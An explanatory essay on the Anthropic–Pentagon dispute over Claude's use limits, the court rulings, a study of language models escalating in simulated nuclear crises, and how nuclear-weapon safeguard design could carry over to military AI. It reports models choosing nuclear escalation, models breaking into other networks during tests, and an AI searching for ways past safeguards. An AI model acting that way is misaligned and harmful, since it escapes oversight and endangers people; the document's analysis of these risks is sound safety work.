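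The two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and once a model was on military systems, the company could not alter it or shut it down. In an emergency, an officer could have broken the terms, with any legal dispute coming afterwards.

A refusal that Anthropic had trained into Claude would have been a bigger obstacle than the contract limits, because removing it would have required training and installing a new model. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A trained refusal was more like an interlock inside the weapon, whereas the contract limits were like the written flight rules of 1962, which an order could set aside at once.

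In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to include an "any lawful use" clause. The heading above the order ended "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people intend.

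That judgement was about how quickly to adopt AI in general, not about what to do during an attack. But the Inquirer reports that Hegseth wanted the military to embrace AI as though the country were at war. If ordinary times count as an emergency, there is no obvious date for restoring a limit once someone relaxes it.

### The missile question

The missile scenario comes from talks between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Albergotti (2026) first reported, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that Michael asked in early December 2025 whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Inquirer gives a similar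 account but describes an intercontinental missile and a January meeting.

Anthropic called the claim "patently false". It said every version of its proposed contract would have let Claude support missile defence.

Michael repeated part of his account in a court declaration. He wrote that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. But on a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said that when he raised the hypersonic missile, the company answered, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that," and that it offered another when he raised a drone swarm.

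Anthropic probably did offer an exception for missile defence, since Michael himself said so. The claim about the telephone call comes from Michael and unnamed officials on his side of the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true if Amodei gave a vague answer in December and the company put an exception into its drafts, or if the call was for cases the contract did not list.

The disagreement carried over into the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic, in which Michael wrote that the company had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to the December meeting. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits in its usage policy.

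### The exclusion and the court rulings

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

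Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out. By then Claude was part of classified systems used in the war against Iran, so American forces kept using it in combat after their own department had declared it a risk.

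Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Government measure | Ruling | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of 27 February to agencies and contractors | California district court ruled them unlawful on 27 August | Blocked |
| Designation under a procurement law dating from 2010 | Same court set it aside on 27 August | Blocked |
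| Designation under a supply chain law of 2018 | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it 2–1 on 25 September | In force when Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. judges had "no quarrel" with the other court's reading of the 2010 law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. But they read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive.

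Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's request for the full court to reconsider the September decision. It is unclear whether the court has answered. Unless it has reversed that decision, the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its supply chain in December 2026. Even without the designation, the Pentagon could choose another supplier, as the California court acknowledged.

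Both courts also had to consider Hegseth's claim of an urgent need, which he had cited to skip the advance notice that the law normally requires. The California court saw no evidence of urgency. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could give notice afterwards, and in April it had already refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A court is therefore unlikely to stop the military from loosening a limit during a crisis.

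### Who should decide

The Pentagon's most obvious argument is that an emergency may not leave time to consult a company. Michael described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little to reach one and explain the problem. An official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." A required call would be like a launch code held outside the chain of command, and SAC feared that such a code might never arrive.

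Michael also argues that no contract can list every future emergency. He said he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise stresses the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The democratic argument is that voters choose the President but not the head of a software company. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "in our Republic" the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

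Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued that a supplier knows where its product fails and may decline to sell it for those uses. Claude is no more accurate in an emergency, even though success is more valuable then. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that under the majority's reading any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

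The lack of time is a convincing reason not to require a telephone call, but it does not show that all limits should be removed. The two sides could have agreed an exception for missile defence in advance, and apparently came close to doing so. Michael's examples are also among the easiest to justify. Shooting down a missile in space endangers few bystanders, and the Pentagon's directive already exempts defences for bases from senior review. Mass surveillance of Americans, the other use in dispute, does not require a decision within 90 seconds.

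His point about unforeseen uses is harder to answer, because a fixed list of exceptions would eventually miss something important. But "any lawful use" removes the outside limit and leaves only the law and the Pentagon's own policies. The department that wants the weapons ready can then waive or rewrite many of the rules that restrain them. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs could approve flights with the Genie rocket for one emergency, but a permanent change also needed approval from the Atomic Energy Commission and the President.

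Trump's June memorandum moved further in the Pentagon's direction. Nguyen and Horowitz write that it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. New contracts must also bar suppliers from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This protects commanders from losing a system during a battle, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may need permission to switch the system off.

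The Pentagon has other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Even if the right person decides to lift a limit, the AI system may behave differently in a crisis than it did in tests. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found signs of this when he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

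On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale where 125 marked nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

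Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. The wins in the table leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use | Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of games | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of games | Once |

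GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its typical peak on the scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and all of its deadline games, which works out to one of six and eight of eight if both sides of its game against itself are counted. If those results were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. Claude's typical peak was about 850 in both conditions, so a deadline does not affect every model the same way.

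GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because a simulated accident raised the action it had chosen, scored at 725 in one case and 950 in the other, to 1,000. A similar accident would probably have mattered much less at its usual peacetime level of 175. Errors during real alerts are more dangerous for the same reason.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took, returning to the starting position, made up about 7% of choices. Payne also cites two studies from 2024. One found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The other found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected their behavior.

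It is less clear that the deadline caused GPT-5.2's change, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadline games included stories about regime survival and fear of a first strike, which might provoke escalation anyway. He thinks the deadline is the better explanation because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios, but concedes that he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the stories.

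The experiment also set its deadlines in turns, not seconds, so a model had as much opportunity to reason on the last turn as on the first. It therefore tested what a model does when it is about to lose for good, rather than when it has 90 seconds to identify a missile.

There are other reasons why simulated choices are weak evidence about systems in military use. Payne's models played heads of state who could launch nuclear weapons, whereas American policy keeps that decision with a human. Their instructions gave them personalities, including one leader with a reputation for unpredictability, and the games rewarded winning territory. A model may also treat a nuclear war differently when nothing suggests that the war is real. A military system would have its own instructions, data and permissions, and would probably use a newer model.

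The results are a reason to test models under time pressure before relying on them in a crisis. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 the most cautious of the three models.

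## Designing safeguards that hold in a crisis

In October 1962, people mostly loosened written rules or altered equipment they could reach with ordinary tools. Safety devices inside a warhead are much harder to tamper with, and most of them don't delay an authorized launch, so a crew has little reason to try. Designers of military AI could, to some extent, also make safeguards that are hard to tamper with and don't delay authorized use, although software is far easier to replace than parts inside a warhead.

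### Devices inside the weapon

An environmental sensor keeps a weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of real use. Elliott writes that the Genie rocket had to speed up and then slow down before it could arm, and that many bombs could not arm below a set altitude. Four practice Genies fell off interceptors during landing, but a live one that fell this way would not have met the rocket's arming condition. Sensors give much less protection when an accident resembles an attack, as the B-52 crash at Goldsboro did.

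Engineers at Sandia described these sensors to the military as "goofproofers", meant to guard against handlers' mistakes. According to the National Security Archive, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

After several crashes in the 1960s, Sandia rethought its designs. Plummer and Greenwood explain in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that engineers had been relying on the effects of an accident to make the weapon safe. The engineers assumed, for example, that a fire would melt solder and break the circuit, but some of these assumptions had no technical basis. The newer designs put the parts needed for a nuclear explosion behind a barrier that blocks electricity and other energy.

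Stronglinks are the gates in this barrier, and the pattern of pulses that opens one often has 24 steps. If each step can go one of two ways, a random sequence has about a one in 17 million chance of matching. Most stronglinks also lock after a single wrong attempt. The Minuteman decoder that worried the Fletcher Committee in 1961 started again after a wrong sequence, so stray signals had unlimited chances to match.

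Weapons typically have two stronglinks, built differently so that the same damage is unlikely to open both. A person has to send the signal for one from outside the weapon. The other uses a signal stored in the weapon, depends on the flight path, and can operate only after the first has opened.

Weaklinks are meant to disable the weapon in fires hot enough to destroy the barrier. A common one is a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to explode and that melts at a fairly low temperature. In some early designs the capacitor was not close to the stronglinks, so a hot spot could have damaged a stronglink before the capacitor melted.

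| Safeguard | What it prevents | Who could still remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sensor | Arming in storage, handling or transport | Specialists who open the weapon |
| Stronglink | Stray electricity reaching the detonators | Specialists who open the weapon; people able to send the right signal can operate it |
| Weaklink | A nuclear explosion after fire has broken the barrier | Specialists who fit a tougher part |
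| Code held away from the weapon | Arming by a crew or a thief | Anyone who holds the code or can order its release |

None of the known loosening of safeguards in October 1962 involved the inside of a warhead. This is evidence only about the sensors, not about stronglinks, which did not exist until about 1973. It is hard to tell whether crews left the sensors alone because they could not reach them or because removing them would have gained nothing.

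Fitting better safety devices to existing weapons took decades. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, argued that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed refitting or retirement, but the government mostly put this off. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned one of the disputed weapons, a short-range missile, from B-52s on alert. The ban applied only in peacetime, so SAC could presumably have reloaded the missiles in a crisis. As late as 1998, the oldest American weapons still had no stronglinks that needed a unique signal, and some had little room for them.

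### Rules that follow from the cases

A safeguard should add very little delay. Keeping the capsules of early bombs separate was the safest arrangement, since there was no complete weapon until someone assembled it, but the armed forces gave it up because assembly took too long. The Navy used a removable part to control some of its weapons but considered it intolerable for submarine missiles because it reduced readiness. At Malmstrom, doing without a second control centre meant waiting six hours, and airmen rewired the system within days.

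Besides being fast, a safeguard has to work whenever a valid order can get through, as SAC's objection to outside codes showed.

The people under pressure should not have the means to remove the safeguard. The airmen at Malmstrom had the spare equipment and the skill to install it. Knowledge alone can be enough. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch one by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

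The person who can lift a safeguard should have a different job from the people who want it lifted, because distance alone does not remove the pressure to lift it. The officers who set aside the Genie ban were far from the airfields, but their job was to get the interceptors away before an attack. The permanent change was much slower, partly because it also needed the consent of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was not responsible for air defence.

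Forces should also write down and rehearse their crisis settings beforehand. In 1962 the 25th Air Division received permission to lift its flying restrictions and then found that it had no list of them. By 1996, Minuteman rules stated exactly what a squadron with one working control centre should do on alert.

But a rehearsal can be dangerous. Exercises with the Army's Pershing II missile ran the launch countdown and stopped it one second before take-off. William Stevens, the Sandia safety official, formally objected because he thought someone could turn an exercise into a real launch. The solution was a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal, so the exercise's safety no longer depended on stopping the countdown in time.

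Waivers should expire, because each renewal gives someone a chance to refuse. ADC's explosives waiver of 26 October 1962 lasted 72 hours, so an airfield that still needed it when the dispersal began to end on 17 November would have required eight consecutive waivers. At Chernobyl, an expiry time might have made the operators reconnect the emergency cooling when the test was postponed, although that would not have prevented the explosion. But officers may renew waivers automatically. A waiver can also run out during an attack, so the system should warn its users early and allow a short, fixed extension.

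Finally, someone outside the unit should have a record of every change. A record that the airmen at Malmstrom could not alter would have shown when they removed the extra launch equipment, which is still unclear, and whether anyone altered the evidence. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 "Dull Sword" reports about Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, some of them about intentional violations. But people can leave their own violations out of a report, so an automatic record is better where the equipment allows one.

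### A time budget for a missile attack

Suppose an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the defender wants to launch before it does. Suppose also, using invented figures, that detecting and assessing the attack takes 8 minutes, reaching the President and getting a decision takes 8, sending and checking the order takes 4, and launching takes 4. That leaves 6 minutes.

The table compares a code that arrives inside the launch order, and that a crew enters in 15 seconds, with a separate approval that takes 5 minutes. It assumes the time for the other steps is normally distributed, with a mean of 24 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

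| | No extra safeguard | Code in the order | Separate approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to spare | 6 min | 5 min 45 s | 1 min |
| Chance of launching too late | 2.3% | 2.8% | 37% |

The code therefore blocks a valid launch about 0.5% of the time, and the approval about 35% of the time. The earlier rule was to loosen a safeguard when q × d × V > u × C, where d is this blocking rate. Suppose the chance of attack (q) is 1%, the added chance of unwanted use (u) is 0.1%, and the two losses (V and C) are equal. The ratio of benefit to harm from loosening is then 0.05 for the code and 3.5 for the approval, so a commander who followed the rule would keep the code and drop the approval.

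Planners would probably weaken the approval long before an attack, by obtaining it in advance or delegating it to someone in the command post. They have much less reason to do this with the code, because it needs no second call and, according to Blair, an order that includes it is no longer than a tweet.

Whether the delay a safeguard adds is acceptable depends on how much time there is to act. Forces that can survive an attack and retaliate later could wait five minutes for approval, provided the person who gives it also survives. For a Patriot crew with one minute to decide, even a 15-second delay takes up a quarter of the time available.

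### Applying the rules to AI settings

For an AI system that helps to select targets, the rules could lead to a procedure like this:

1. In peacetime, testers try out two complete sets of settings, one normal and one for a crisis. The crisis set might lower the score needed to flag a target from 95 to 90 and require one human reviewer instead of two.
2. An office outside the unit signs both sets digitally. The signature is a number computed from the file with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes a single character. The system refuses settings without a valid signature.
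3. When an alert begins, the commander requests the crisis set. A second keyholder outside the unit releases it, preferably in the same message that raises the alert.
4. After 72 hours the system returns to its normal settings unless both keyholders renew the crisis set.
5. The system sends a record of each change to an archive that the unit cannot edit.

The commander could change settings within seconds, but only to ones that somebody had already tested. The second keyholder should not be responsible for the same mission, or the arrangement would resemble two missile crews in one room. Plummer and Greenwood describe a useful model from nuclear weapon design, a safety group with its own management and funding. The group lists every departure from the safety principles and does not rate a weapon as acceptable.

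Hardware can set limits that software settings cannot change. The simplest way is to leave out the connection between the AI system and the weapon, so that a person has to operate separate equipment to fire. A separate chip could also pass on only a few launch commands an hour. That would limit the damage from a runaway error, but it would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, which was shot down in a single mistaken engagement.

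Approval should also take a form that the AI system cannot produce. A typed "approved" is a poor signal because a language model can write it, while a signature from a separate device is much harder to fake. This matters more for AI than for bombs because an AI system may search for a way past a safeguard, whereas a fire could produce the pattern that opens a stronglink only by chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine tests, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The settings therefore need protection from the AI system as well as from its operators.

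The weaklink, a part that disables a bomb by failing early in a fire, is harder to copy in an AI system. The equivalent would be for the system to lose its permission to act whenever its log or review screen failed. Nobody needs a bomb to work after a fire, but soldiers under attack need their air defences and would soon find a way around an automatic shutdown. Falling back to slower human control would be safer than switching the system off completely.

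### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals that draw on nuclear experience mostly concern which tasks to give AI, not how to lock its settings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) grew out of a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February. It recommends "firebreaks" to stop a tool introduced for a supporting job, such as maintenance, from gradually being used for riskier decisions. Each such change in use would require a new review, tests and authorisation. It also recommends testing the people and the AI together under realistic conditions, including false alarms.

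The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks set up in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) relies more on limits that countries impose on themselves, because international agreements on AI would be hard to verify. A government can adopt such limits more quickly, but it can also lift them on its own.

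An older proposal borrows a method from civilian nuclear power. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest a numerical cap on the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, such as one in 10 million per year. Engineers would trace each chain of failures that could lead to a launch and multiply the probabilities. Suppose an AI system invents a threat once in ten years, other systems fail to correct it one time in 100, and people also miss it one time in 100. The risk is

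0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the cap. If people under pressure miss the error half the time, the rate rises to one in 2,000 per year. An assessment based only on peacetime behaviour would therefore greatly underestimate the risk in a crisis. Saltini and Pan accept that it may prove impossible to estimate these probabilities with confidence.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI developers for borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering while weakening their meaning. The same could happen with nuclear terms. Sandia argued for refitting old weapons by showing officials parts that had been through fire and crushing. A software check should not be called a "stronglink" unless it has been tested as severely.

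### What these designs cannot prevent

Anyone who controls the computers can replace the software, including the part that checks signatures. A new model may behave differently under the same settings, so the signature should cover the model too, and each new version should need new tests. Even then, a unit with its own copy of a model could run it on another machine. Hardware that accepts only signed software would make this harder, but people could still buy other hardware.

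The owner of a system can also order its safeguards loosened. Kennedy reportedly lifted his own ban on loading the F-100s, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lets a senior official waive most of its special review of autonomous weapons. A second keyholder who works for the same government can usually be overruled or replaced. A design can at most make the owner decide openly and leave a record.

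A crisis mode may increase the total risk, because an approved setting is easier to use than an improvised one. Suppose improvised settings are 50 times as risky as normal ones, but a force uses them only one day a year. They add as much risk as 49 normal days. A tested crisis mode might be only five times as risky, but if commanders use it 20 days a year, it adds as much risk as 80 normal days. Something similar happened when the Genie exception of 1962 became a rule in 1964. An outside office should therefore count how often commanders use the crisis mode and question them if the number rises.

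### When a safeguard could block a needed defence

A safeguard that nobody can remove quickly might stop soldiers from defending themselves. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) compares the limits in Anthropic's contract with those that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. He recalls planning around restrictions that allowed perhaps 100 of the 2,500 troops in a district to go into combat. In the interview he reproduces, Pentagon official Emil Michael complains of 25 pages of restrictions on AI.

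A safeguard against accidents can also stop a weapon from working when it is needed. The W47 warhead contained a neutron-absorbing wire that had to be pulled out before the weapon could work. Elliott writes that the wire grew brittle with age and could break as the mechanism pulled it out. The part left inside could have disabled the weapon, and engineers had to modify the warheads already in service.

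The W47 is a good reason to test safeguards as thoroughly as weapons, but not to do without them. Many restrictions can also include exceptions from the start. For example, a crisis setting for base defence could allow immediate fire at drones but still require approval for strikes on people or buildings.

The need for speed also varies much more than the missile example suggests. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military made plans to intercept the ship, but the report was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Biddle adds that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model. A ship at 15 knots covers only 15 nautical miles in an hour,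 so a rule that someone must check the original sources would have had almost no drawback. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that delay can calm a nuclear crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy.

These replies do not cover an unforeseen emergency. For defensive weapons, designers could add an override that works at once but breaks a physical seal, alerts an outside office and stays on only until the attack ends. The commander could act first and explain later. Such an override would be too permissive for nuclear weapons, or for any system where a single mistake could start a war.
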